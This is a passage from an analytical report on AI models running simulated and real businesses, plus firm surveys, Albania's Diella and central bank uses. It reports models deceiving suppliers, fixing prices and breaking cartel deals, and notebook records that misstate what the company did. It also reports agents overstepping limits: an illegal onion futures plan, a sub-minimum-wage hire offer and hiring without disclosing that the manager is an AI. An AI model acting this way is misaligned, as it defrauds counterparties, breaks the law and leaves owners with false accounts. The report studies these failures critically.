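The rule's success also depended on human judgement. People decided what kind of rule to try after looking at pilot runs, and the simulator then let them test 24 versions for free. The models, by contrast, had to learn about the market while running a company in it. A real firm can't repeat the same 500 days dozens of times, but one with years of sales records could test a restocking rule in much the same way. For routine decisions like that, a firm might use a model to propose and test a rule, and ordinary software to follow it. A director can read such a rule in a minute and defend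 it to the owners, which is much harder with thousands of separate decisions by a model.

Yan and colleagues also measured how each executive affected its rivals. On average, the other seven companies together ended about $350,000 better off when Astra replaced the rule as a company's chief executive, and $221,000 worse off when Sol did. Sol seems to have won more customers from its rivals, while companies competing with Astra cut their spending by more than they lost in sales. These effects varied greatly between runs. An owner who looked only at the company's own accounts would still have slightly preferred Sol, because its gain over the rule was larger than Astra's.

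### Contests with people

The three newer benchmarks, YC-Bench, CEO-Bench and CEO Arena, include no human players. The original Vending-Bench had one, a beginner who ended with $844 after five hours, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,200. A single beginner's result is weak evidence of how human managers would perform.

In a larger contest in 2024, GPT-4o and 344 people, including students and senior bank executives, ran companies in a simulation of the American car industry. Hamza Mudassir and colleagues, some of them at the University of Cambridge, described it in the Harvard Business Review article *AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs*. GPT-4o beat the best people on most measures, including market share and profitability, but a virtual board dismissed it sooner than the strongest students. The model had tuned its company closely to normal conditions and coped badly with shocks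 such as the collapse in demand during the pandemic. The bank executives made a similar mistake.

GPT-4o is now several generations old, so the contest is better evidence of how to test executives than of who would win today. Without the board, GPT-4o would have looked like the better chief executive. A benchmark that reports only average profit could miss the same weakness in a newer model.

### Conduct when only money counts

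Vending-Bench scores a model only on its final balance, and models have repeatedly lied and fixed prices to raise it. The price-fixing occurs in the Arena version, where several models run vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 were all buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. According to a TechCrunch article quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately undercut them by lowering its own price to $2.14.

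Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechFeed reports that Sol finished first with about $7,400 and Opus 5 second with about $7,000. Unlike the sellers in the two-seller pricing experiments, these models agreed in writing on a minimum price. Competition law in most countries forbids such agreements.

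Models also deceived their suppliers. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, the model falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. It also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of another simulation. Opus 5 invented rival bids and ignored refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). The three models Andon Labs tested in September did not collude, but all deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

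It is less clear whether misconduct increases profit. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that behaved better than earlier ones and earned less, which suggests that honesty reduces profit. But GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena without deceiving anyone, according to Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*. Opus 5.5 deceived its suppliers and still earned less than Opus 5. These models differ in skill as well as honesty, so the comparisons don't show how honesty alone affects profit. A better test would run the same model many times with and without an instruction to be honest, and compare the profits.

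The simulation may also make lying too easy. Chen and colleagues point out that a language model plays the suppliers in Vending-Bench and can reward promises no real supplier would believe. A simulated supplier also cannot sue if it discovers a lie. TechRepublic cautions that the results do not prove Opus 5 would act this way in a live business.

Firms should still take these reports seriously, because many would give a model much the same goal. Good scores for general honesty may not be enough reassurance. According to TechFeed, Anthropic had announced five days before the reports about Opus 5 that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. A firm that wants a model to deal honestly with suppliers has to include honesty in its instructions and check the emails it sends them, because a lie will not show up in the bank balance.

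### What the simulations leave out

Every simulated company is simpler than a real one and leaves out matters that take up much of a real manager's week. CEO-Bench omits compliance, security and fundraising, and reduces the product to a quality score, so no model can win by inventing a new product. CEO Arena has no loans, labour market or regulators, and its companies cannot message each other. In YC-Bench, the company cannot hire or dismiss anyone, and its employees never resign or refuse an order.

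The opponents are also milder than real ones, because they are other models or programmed rules, not people who study a model's habits to exploit them. A real rival or supplier could also try hidden commands, as the cheating businesses did in Microsoft's simulated market. Project Vend and Andon Market, where models have run real shops, close some of these gaps.

The simulations also have almost nobody for the chief executive to answer to. When 16 companies in CEO Arena went bankrupt, no supplier went unpaid, no employee lost a job, no owner could ask why, and no court could order anyone to pay. The model's own notes would be an obvious place for a real board to look for an explanation, but they can mislead. Directors who relied on Claude Sonnet 4.6's notebook in YC-Bench would have believed that the company took one contract at a time, when it was working on seven at once on average and as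 many as 16. They would have needed the record of accepted contracts to find out what the company was really doing.

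## Real businesses handed to a model, and surveys of what firms delegate

Since 2025, Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, has also put models in charge of a few real shops, where the goods cost money, staff can be late and customers haggle. These shops show what a model does with a lot of authority. Surveys and usage records from thousands of ordinary firms give a rougher idea of how much authority those firms give models.

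### The shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes a shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran for about a month in the company's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and decided when to reorder, with instructions to make a profit and not run out of money. It could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers on Slack. People from Andon Labs stocked the shop and, without telling Claudius, acted as its wholesaler.

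Claudius found suppliers quickly, even for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and refused to order harmful goods. It was much worse at making money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time told customers to send money to an account it had invented. It only once raised a price because of high demand, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. Da Costa's *Claude AI Tried Running a Shop and Failed Spectacularly* puts the loss at $200 out of $1,000.

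Discounts caused much of the damage. Claudius gave Anthropic's employees 25% off, even though they made up 99% of its customers. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius agreed and announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

At the end of March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' fictional address, and the next morning it promised to wear a blue blazer while delivering goods. Anthropic never found out what triggered this. The contract claim would worry an owner more than the blazer, because anyone who relied on Claudius's account of its dealings would have had a false record of what the shop had agreed to.

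Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run such a shop. But it thought that better tools and instructions could fix many of the failures, and that firms would adopt an AI manager once it matched people's performance at a lower cost in some cases.

### A second attempt, with an AI chief executive

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers the months up to December. Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, ran the shop with better software. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, look up suppliers' prices in a browser and collect a customer's money before ordering. Anthropic still gave it no means of payment, so a person had to approve every purchase. Buying was therefore at the third level of delegation, approval, while Claudius could quote prices without asking a person. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New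 York and London.

Anthropic counts procedures among the changes that helped most. Claudius had to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. Its prices went up and its promised delivery times got longer, but both became more realistic. However, Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the procedures over the same months, and its employees were also getting tired of haggling, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the checks.

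Another change was to give Claudius a boss, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive, set sales targets and announced that every financial decision needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved. Cash also refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently, but it granted about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of these gave up the full price of an item, whereas a discount would have given up only part of it. An owner who tracked only discounts would have thought the chief executive was doing well. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite its chief executive.

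Claudius and Cash ran on the same model, which Anthropic thinks is why Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots. Some nights the two messaged each other until morning about "eternal transcendence". A third agent was more useful. It designed and ordered T-shirts and other merchandise, which left Claudius to concentrate on food and drink. This evidence comes from only one small business, but it suggests that a firm gains more from dividing work between copies of a model than from having one copy supervise another.

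Neither agent recognised that a contract they were considering was illegal. An engineer asked whether the shop would agree in advance on a price for a large amount of onions in January. Cash, one of the agents, proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere, and the shop would pay the difference if the market price was higher and receive it if the price was lower. At $0.80 a pound, the shop would have owed $60. The United States has banned trading in onion futures since 1958, and the agents dropped the plan only after another employee told them about the ban. A spending limit would not have prevented this, because the sum was tiny and this type of contract is illegal at any size.

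Claudius exceeded its authority in other ways. When an employee reported shoplifting, it tried to hire that employee as a guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It also announced that a staff member had been elected chief executive, based only on a colleague's claim about the votes.

Customers outside the company were harder on the system. Anthropic lent it to the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*, where people at first approved each order and later let the agent spend up to $80 on its own, according to Futurism's *King Claudius*. The agent started with $1,000 and was soon in debt. The journalists got a free PlayStation from it, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*. The $80 limit applied to the agent's purchases but did not restrict what it gave away.

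### Andon Market

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, a $100,000 budget, a company card and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the name, stock, prices and opening hours, and hired a muralist and the staff. It works through email, a phone line and the shop's security cameras. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna advertised the jobs online and offered some applicants work after one phone call of 5 to 15 minutes, without always mentioning that it was an AI.

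In a post called *On Running a Real Business*, Luna describes making dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, including orders of tinned seafood and changes to the staff schedule. It refers broken tools and doubts about strategy to "the Board", the people at Andon Labs. By this account, most of the shop's business is at the fourth level, supervision. But the largest commitment was the lease, which Accounting Today reports Andon Labs took on at $7,500 a month for three years. That comes to $270,000, nearly three times Luna's whole budget.

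Luna, an AI running a store in San Francisco, has not made a profit. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that a visitor in the first weeks found empty front windows, no price tags and many candles. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, then put 999 of them on sale. It lost the staff schedule the day after the opening. In June, two psychiatrists tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline, but the employee in the shop could not take their money because nobody had authorised it. A human manager usually leaves someone able to take payments when they go home. The Next Web reports that the purchase took two weeks of emails and the mugs arrived broken.

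By late summer $61,200 of the budget was left, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* gives the loss as $62,000, which is so close to that remaining balance that somebody has probably confused the two. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, blames the loss on Luna's leniency and poor business sense. The rent may matter more, because if it came out of the same budget, five months of it would account for $37,500 of the $38,800 that had gone. In September a visit reported by SFGate found no customers and a shop losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

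### Who dismissed the employee

On 14 August Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired a staff member, which to its knowledge was the first time an AI boss had done so. The published accounts describe the decision step by step.

Six days before hiring anyone, Luna wrote a staff handbook. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that, under the handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal. One employee then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, once opening the shop 68 minutes late while working alone. According to TechFeed, Luna formally recorded six of the late arrivals and let the other eleven pass. The handbook was no longer in the notes Luna was working from.

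Staff at Andon Labs saw that nothing was happening, so they told Luna to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna found the handbook and proposed a warning. A staff member then pointed out that the employee had already had warnings. Luna reviewed the record again, listed the lateness, misuse of the company card, ignored instructions and general unreliability, and recommended dismissal, with a final written warning and a two-week improvement plan as an alternative. Andon Labs reviewed and accepted the recommendation to dismiss. Luna had advised giving the news in a conversation, so a person delivered it, according to Pirate Wires (2026).

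| Step | Who took it | Level of delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule on lateness | Luna | 4, supervision |
| Responding to the late arrivals | Luna, which let most of them pass | 4, supervision |
| Noticing that Luna was not applying the rule | Andon Labs | None |
| Reopening the case | Andon Labs | None |
| Proposing a warning | Luna | 2, recommendation |
| Pointing out the earlier warnings | Andon Labs | None |
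| Proposing dismissal, with an alternative | Luna | 2, recommendation |
| Reviewing the proposal and deciding | Andon Labs | None |
| Telling the employee | A person | None |

Andon Labs was the legal employer throughout, so it would very likely have had to answer any claim for unfair dismissal. The dismissal was at level two, or at most level three if one treats Luna's recommendation as a decision awaiting approval. The headlines suggested level four or five, with an AI firing somebody on its own authority.

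Even level two may overstate Luna's part in the decision. An owner who asks a manager whether an employee is really the right fit usually makes the expected answer fairly clear. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, also thought Luna seemed to have been led to the decision, and Andon Labs acknowledged that Luna "needed a nudge". In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Andon Labs had both formal and real authority, although the public credited Luna with the decision.

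The accounts differ on what happened before the prompt. The Next Web reports that Luna had issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months. TechFeed cites an earlier Andon Labs report that Luna and the agent running Andon's Stockholm café had between them approved all 26 leave requests and given no warning for 27 unexcused late arrivals. The two accounts may cover different periods. The difference would matter to an employee contesting the dismissal, because the second recommendation rested on those warnings.

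Andon Labs also put the case to seven models, three times each. Four of them recommended dismissal every time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never did. The older GPT-4o, tested separately, recommended it in 20% of runs. More capable models generally recommended dismissal more consistently. These results give a firm some idea of what a model will recommend when asked, but little evidence of whether it would raise the matter unprompted, which Luna had failed to do.

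Luna did no better at hiring a successor. It recommended a candidate who had missed the first interview, and in all 21 replays the models recommended the same person, treating frequent job changes as broad experience. When reminded of the employee who had just left, they asked for references first in 18 of the 21. Luna could not reach any of the referees, but gave the candidate a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring them. Andon Labs finally added another one-sentence rule, requiring at least one reference. None came, so it did not hire the candidate.

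Petersson told reporters that a human manager would have dismissed the employee much sooner. Luna's staff mostly describe a boss who is hardly there. Pirate Wires reports that one called the job the easiest he had ever had and was more worried that the shop made no money. Others found working under an AI "nauseating" and "disgusting", according to Ynetnews. Leniency can also harm employees. Luna once approved a schedule of seven workdays in a row, which may have broken California's labour law. Petersson expects the leniency to fade as developers train models to pursue goals more ruthlessly.

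### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 and put an agent called Mona in charge, with human baristas behind the counter. Mona runs on Google's Gemini, so its behavior suggests that Luna's habits are not peculiar to Claude. In its first week of ordering, Mona bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches, to avoid having fresh ones spoil. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*).

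Mona coped better with official requirements. Fortune (2026) reports that the café passed an inspection by Swedish labour inspectors. Inspectors have written rules and ask for particular documents, which suits a language model, but there are no published rules for how many tomatoes a quiet café needs.

The café's finances have been poor from the start. In the first few weeks it took in a little over $5,700 and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of about $21,000, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* and The Hustle. In the most recent account, from 12 November, Tuutti (2026) reports fewer than ten purchases on most days (*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*). On many days, the fees for running the model equal or exceed the café's revenue.

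People who compare a model with a manager usually leave out those fees, assuming that a model's decisions cost almost nothing. Mona has to read messages, check stock and plan shifts whether the café sells ten coffees or three hundred. Unlike a single café, a chain with hundreds of cafés could spread much of that work across all of them. The cost per decision will probably keep falling, which would make the fees a weaker objection next year.

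These businesses don't show that models run shops worse than people do. Many new shops and cafés lose money in their first months, and no human manager ran a shop comparable to Andon Market with the same rent and budget. CEO Arena compared models with a fixed rule, but the real shops have no such baseline. They also attract curious visitors and pranksters, who aren't typical customers. Andon Labs makes its money by testing AI, so it benefits when an odd mistake reaches the newspapers. Barmann calls the San Francisco shop a stunt, though one that may anticipate ordinary businesses.

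The shops are better evidence about particular failures. Luna forgot its own handbook, and Claudius and Cash both missed the law on onions. We can recognize these failures without knowing how a human would have performed. The shops also show how much unseen human work supports an "autonomous" business. People signed the lease, got the permits, employed the staff, stacked the shelves and stepped in when a contract was illegal.

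### What ordinary firms report

Ordinary firms seem to delegate much less. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulate British finance, surveyed almost 120 banks, insurers and other firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, published in November 2024. Three-quarters of the firms used AI. They reported that 55% of their uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% involved fully autonomous decisions. Some other systems could make a range of decisions themselves but were designed to involve people in critical or ambiguous ones.

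The 2% is a share of uses, not of decisions. A tool that three lawyers use to summarise contracts counts as one use, and so does a program that blocks suspicious card payments and may make millions of decisions a day. Fully autonomous systems could therefore make most of the automated decisions in British finance while accounting for only 2% of uses. The survey is a good baseline for late 2024, but it is a poor guide to late 2026, because models of the kind behind ChatGPT made up only 17% of the uses and agents that could buy things were not yet widely available.

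Most of the firms (84%) had named someone to answer for their approach to AI. But 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, often because another company had built it, while 34% claimed to understand it completely. Some of the people named must be like a superior who signs whatever subordinates send up.

Usage records don't rely on firms' descriptions of themselves. For its Economic Index, Anthropic sorts samples of about a million conversations with Claude into "augmentation", where a person works through a task with the model, and "automation", where the person hands the task over. The September 2025 edition also covered businesses that connect Claude directly to their own software. Automation made up 77% of these businesses' exchanges with Claude, compared with about half in the ordinary chat application. By November 2025, augmentation was slightly more common than automation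 in the chat application, at 52% to 45%.

The three-quarters figure counts automated tasks, whether or not they involve a business decision. A firm that has Claude translate a manual has delegated no economic decision, and 44% of the business traffic concerned computing and mathematics, mostly programming. Anthropic also sees only the text that goes in and out, so if a purchasing system asks Claude to fill in an order, Anthropic can't tell whether the order goes straight to the supplier or waits for the buyer's signature. The figures show that firms hand over whole pieces of work far more readily than individuals do, but they don't distinguish the third level of delegation from the fifth.

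*Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, draws on established business surveys of almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% of firms reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week, and a quarter never used it. With so little use, they are probably consulting it rather than delegating decisions to it. The survey is less informative about agents elsewhere in the firm, which can work without taking up any of the executive's time.

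In a 2025 poll by the careers website Resume Builder, about 60% of 1,342 American managers said they used AI in decisions about the people who report to them, and around a fifth of those users said they often let it decide without human input. That would put far more decisions at level five than the British regulators found. The wording probably explains part of the gap. A manager who asks ChatGPT to compare two employees and follows its answer may say the AI decided, while a bank's compliance department would record a human decision with software support. The bank and its regulator also have reason to prefer the second description. The poll's percentages deserve little weight, because it recruited managers online for a website that wanted publicity.

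Both descriptions can be true of the same event, because one concerns formal authority and the other real authority. A survey of who signs off on decisions will show people in charge nearly everywhere. To learn who really decides, a researcher would have to measure how often managers depart from the model's recommendation and whether they could explain why. Gilman (2025) reports on managers who ask an AI whether to fire someone, and quotes advice that firms need training and clear guidelines on this. That is the same level of delegation as Luna's recommendation, but no laboratory is monitoring it.

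### Limits that firms set on their agents

Firms that let agents act usually restrict them in one of the ways that Andon Labs and Anthropic tried. They withhold a tool, as Anthropic did with payment. They cap each transaction, require approval above some amount, or let the agent act while someone keeps the power to stop it. In October 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop the model mid-task.

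The comparison with an insider makes sense because firms already know how to limit employees they trust. A bank, for example, doesn't let the same clerk create and release a payment, however honest the clerk is.

Some firms have instead presented agents as colleagues, with names and places on the organisation chart. The consultancy BCG studied this practice, and Fortune (2026) reports that it backfired. Matthew Kropp of BCG said that employees who worked with such "AI employees" became lazier because they felt they could shift accountability onto the software. Managers had hoped that human traits would make staff more willing to use the tools, but in many companies the practice had the opposite effect. Kropp says a person has to be responsible for each process. Luna and Seymour Cash, with their names and job titles, are extreme cases of this practice.

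The power to stop an agent helps when somebody notices a harmful action in time. It would have stopped the onion contract, because an employee happened to read the conversation and knew the law. It would not have helped with the late employee, because Luna was not in the middle of any task, and an observer watching for dangerous actions would have seen a polite manager replying "no worries". To catch failures like this, a firm needs a scheduled check, such as a weekly comparison of the time sheets with the handbook. Ordinary software can run the check and send the result to a named person who has to act on it.

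## Governments that give models a part in economic decisions

Governments have also begun to give models a part in economic decisions. They are risking taxpayers' money, whereas Andon Labs risked its own on its shops. In the best-known case, Albania's prime minister announced in 2025 that a program called Diella would become a minister.

### How a chatbot became a minister

Diella began in January 2025 as an AI assistant on e-Albania, the portal where Albanians request state documents. According to Akin's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), it helped people find documents and navigate the site. On 11 September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a member of his new cabinet, in charge of public procurement. It was to assess every bid independently, and Rama promised tenders "100% free of corruption".

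Corruption was a real problem in Albania. Brojka (2026), in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, counts 30 former high officials prosecuted in corruption cases and 10 officials convicted. Procurement is also an obvious place to try software, because every tender produces documents that a program can read and compare.

The legal documents gave Diella a smaller role than the announcement had. On 12 September President Bajram Begaj signed a decree that appointed only Rama. Article 2 of the decree made the prime minister responsible for "the establishment and functioning" of Diella's ministry, according to Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government*. The president's office said Article 2 gave the prime minister a specific function, Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the 'Virtual Minister' Be Carried Out?* reports. When journalists asked whether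 this violated the constitution, Begaj did not go as far as calling Diella's role a ministerial post, according to CP24's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025). The later decree appointing 16 ministers left Diella out, and the Albanian Government's list of the cabinet mentions Diella only in the entry for Rama.

Legally, Albania has no AI minister. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains that the constitution requires every member of the cabinet to be a natural person. Prime Minister Edi Rama is accountable for Diella, and parliament can question and remove him. Accountability is clearer here than in many firms, but that helps little with a single tender. A company that loses a contract because of a wrong score needs an official who can explain the score, and the decree names nobody below the prime minister.

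A month after the announcement, DW found no evidence that Diella had a real part in any decision. The government had given no details of Diella's training data, its code or the people supervising it, and the IT specialist Besmir Semanaj called it "just a chatbot". By then, Diella had addressed parliament by video, and opposition members had walked out. The communications professor Artan Fuga told DW that the opposition had ended up debating an avatar instead of the government's programme. If Fuga is right, the title of minister drew attention away from the person responsible.

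### The agency that built it

Albania's National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed Diella. AKSHI runs the state's digital infrastructure and is under the prime minister's authority, according to Tirana Times. In December 2025, the country's special anti-corruption prosecutors announced charges against AKSHI's director and others.

IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarises reporting on the case by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. Prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, some in cash hidden in wine boxes. Authorities have ordered the seizure of more than 40 million euros in property, vehicles and money. The director, the deputy director and two owners of technology companies face charges, but as of August 2026 prosecutors had not indicted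 any of them. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development.

The accusations do not show that anyone tampered with Diella, but they are relevant because a program that cannot be bribed still follows instructions from people who might take bribes. Suppose a ministry wants to buy laptops, and an official writes a specification that only a favoured supplier's laptop meets. A program that scores the bids correctly will choose that supplier. Brojka also warns that if corrupt officials decided many past tenders, a model trained on those tenders may learn to favour the same winners and make the result look legitimate.

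Prosecutors also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. If so, the people behind the threats saw a losing bidder's appeals as a serious obstacle. An AI system that evaluates bids would need to give losing bidders reasons specific enough to challenge, so that appeals remain effective.

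### What Albania announced in November 2026

On 17 November 2026 Rama presented a new procurement model, in which a central purchasing body buys for the ministries. Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, the government's account of the event, says that technology will support every step but people will still make the decisions. About a week earlier, Rama had told an audience in Paris that Albania was aiming for procurement entirely by AI, according to 24 Orë's *IA do të jetë ndryshim loje*.

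| Task | Announced role of AI | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Helping citizens find documents | Diella answers questions on e-Albania | In use since January 2025 |
| Gathering a bidder's certificates | Diella opens a file drawn from more than 40 public registers | Planned |
| Writing specifications and setting the maximum price | Diella supervises | Planned |
| Analysing risks and drafting tender documents | AI assists | Planned |
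| Examining and evaluating bids | Diella supervises | Planned |
| Awarding the contract | In 2025, Diella was to ensure it; now people decide | People decide |

On the same day, the public broadcaster reported that a second assistant, Gjoni, would soon join Diella (Kokonozi, 2026, *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*). No published account shows that either assistant has decided a tender.

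Officials have given conflicting dates for the system's start. In July 2026 Rama expected a first test in 2027 and possible use from 2028, according to Gazeta Tema's *AI procurement system could be tested next year, PM says* (2026). In September the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, was aiming for autumn 2027, according to the text of Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, though its headline could also mean autumn 2026. On 7 October Koha Jonë's *Ibrahimaj* (2026) quoted her as expecting to begin "within the autumn of this year".

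In a November speech, Rama said the government was ready to start building the new electronic system, so AI cannot have been due to evaluate bids in it that same autumn. The October date may refer to preparations. A test in 2027 with regular use from 2028 fits the other statements best, but this schedule depends on a system that nobody had yet built.

If the plan goes ahead, AI will be at the second or third level of delegation, recommending an award or preparing one for approval. How much authority officials keep will depend on how many evaluations they have time to examine. A tender committee that receives a ranked list with 200 pages of reasons and has little time to read them may approve it for the same reasons as Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior.

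It will also be hard to tell whether Diella has reduced corruption. In the November speech Rama said that procedures without prior publication had fallen from 31% of the total in 2012 to 2.4% last year, and that 23% of Albanian contracts had a single bidder, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. Albania achieved these figures without AI evaluation, so they cannot later be credited to it. They can also miss fraud, since a tender with three bidders looks competitive even if the bidders have secretly agreed on the winner. A better test would be to run the system on old tenders, including some in which courts have since found fraud, and count how many of the fraudulent ones it flags and how many honest ones it flags by mistake.

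Other countries mostly use AI earlier in the process. Brojka cites a 2025 survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in which 54% of the AI models used in procurement supported planning before a tender and 31% supported the tender itself. Brazil's comptroller uses a system called Alice to detect signs of fraud, and Portugal's Court of Auditors uses AI to make up for a shortage of staff. Both systems look for faults in decisions that people have made. A false alarm wastes some of an investigator's time, which is less serious than a wrong score that can make an honest company lose the contract.

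### Models as policy advisers

A government can also ask a model for advice without giving it an official post. In an early test, *Loquacity and Visible Emotion* (2023), Claudia Biancotti and Carolina Camassa of the Bank of Italy asked ChatGPT to write a policy brief of the kind a senior economist prepares for the bank's board before a decision. ChatGPT suggested a sensible structure and wrote long, grammatical text within seconds. But it needed considerable expert supervision, which used up part of the time saved, and a careless user could get a brief that was wrong, superficial or irrelevant.

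Biancotti and Camassa considered superficiality an especially serious problem for advice to senior officials. A board member who finds a wrong inflation figure can correct it, but a missing objection that would have changed the decision is harder to notice, particularly if the rest of the brief reads well.

The verdict describes ChatGPT in 2023, and later models reason and search far better. In newer tests, models also make decisions instead of writing about them. Iñaki Aldasoro and Ajit Desai (2025), in *AI Agents for Cash Management in Payment Systems*, gave a ChatGPT reasoning model the job of a bank's cash manager, who has to decide which payments to send at once and which to hold back. If a bank has 10 million euros available and sends all of it in the morning, it may have nothing left for an urgent payment at noon. If it holds back too much, other banks wait for their money.

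Without special training, the model kept a reserve for possible urgent payments, put important payments first and balanced speed against the need for cash. Aldasoro and Desai concluded that general-purpose models could automate routine cash management. Their scenarios were simple and no real bank was involved, so the test supports a supervised trial more than full delegation. The result is still much more favourable than the one from 2023, partly because the task is easier to define. Everyone agrees that a bank should be able to make an urgent payment, and it is clear by the evening whether it could, but there is no such test for a brief on whether to raise interest rates.

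### Simulated rate-setting committees

Researchers have also used models to imitate the committees that set interest rates, mainly the US Federal Reserve's Federal Open Market Committee. In *MiniFed* (2024), Sungil Seok and colleagues had language-model agents play the committee's members in a five-stage meeting that ended in a vote. They reported that the simulation projected the interest rate accurately and that the agents behaved like the people they represented.

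In *FOMC In Silico*, Sophia Kazinnik and Tara Sinclair (2025) simulated the FOMC's July 2025 meeting, giving each agent a profile based on a real member's background and public statements. The agents settled close to the actual decision to leave the rate between 4.25% and 4.5%. Adding political pressure to the scenario made the simulated committee more divided. These simulations are probably most useful for what-if questions like this, which a central bank could not safely test on its real members.

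A good fit to past decisions can be misleading, because the model may have memorized them. A model trained in 2024 was trained on thousands of articles about what the Federal Reserve did in 2022. *Total Recall?* (2025), by Leland Crane, Akhil Karra and Paul Soto of the Federal Reserve Board, tested models for this problem. The models reproduced many recent economic statistics precisely, but mixed the first published figures with later revisions. They also tended to treat data as available before it had been published. A simulated committee with that fault votes using information the real one lacked. Simulating meetings held after a model's training ended avoids the problem, but there are only eight scheduled meetings a year.

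Interest rate decisions are also easy to predict much of the time. From 2023 to 2025 the Federal Reserve held 24 scheduled meetings. A rule that always predicted a repeat of the previous meeting's choice to raise, hold or cut would have been right at 18 of them, or 75%. A model that was right 80% of the time would be only slightly more accurate than this rule, which uses no economics. The six meetings where the committee changed course would be a better test, but they are too few to show whether a model's success was due to luck.

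Even if a language model perfectly imitated the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, that would not show that it sets rates well. American inflation passed 5% in 2021, but the committee did not raise rates until March 2022, which many economists consider too late. The language model would have waited too. To show that a different decision would have been better, a researcher needs an economic model to estimate what would have happened next, and economists disagree about which one to use.

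### What central banks use models for

Central banks describe much more limited uses. Michele Bullock, the governor of the Reserve Bank of Australia, said in a 2025 lecture, *Technology and the Future of Central Banking*, that the bank was not using AI to set monetary or any other policy. It was using AI to make its staff more efficient, for example by helping them search and summarise documents. A 2023 European Central Bank blog post by Myriam Moufakkir, *Careful embrace: AI and the ECB*, listed tasks such as classifying data, collecting prices from websites and helping bank supervisors find information. Germany's Bundesbank has built a tool called MILA that scores how strongly each sentence of a central bank's statement points towards higher or lower interest rates.

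These uses are all at the first level of delegation, where the model informs the people who decide. Committees almost certainly still vote on rates themselves, but they can only consider the information they receive. Suppose economists interview 300 firms before a meeting and a model condenses the notes to two pages. If 12 small exporters report that their customers have suddenly stopped ordering, the model may leave them out as unrepresentative, although they could be the first sign of a recession. An economist who read all 300 notes might also leave them out, but could remember them when the next bad figure arrived. A central bank can guard against this by having someone compare a random sample of the notes with the summary.

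### Contracts and grants in the United States

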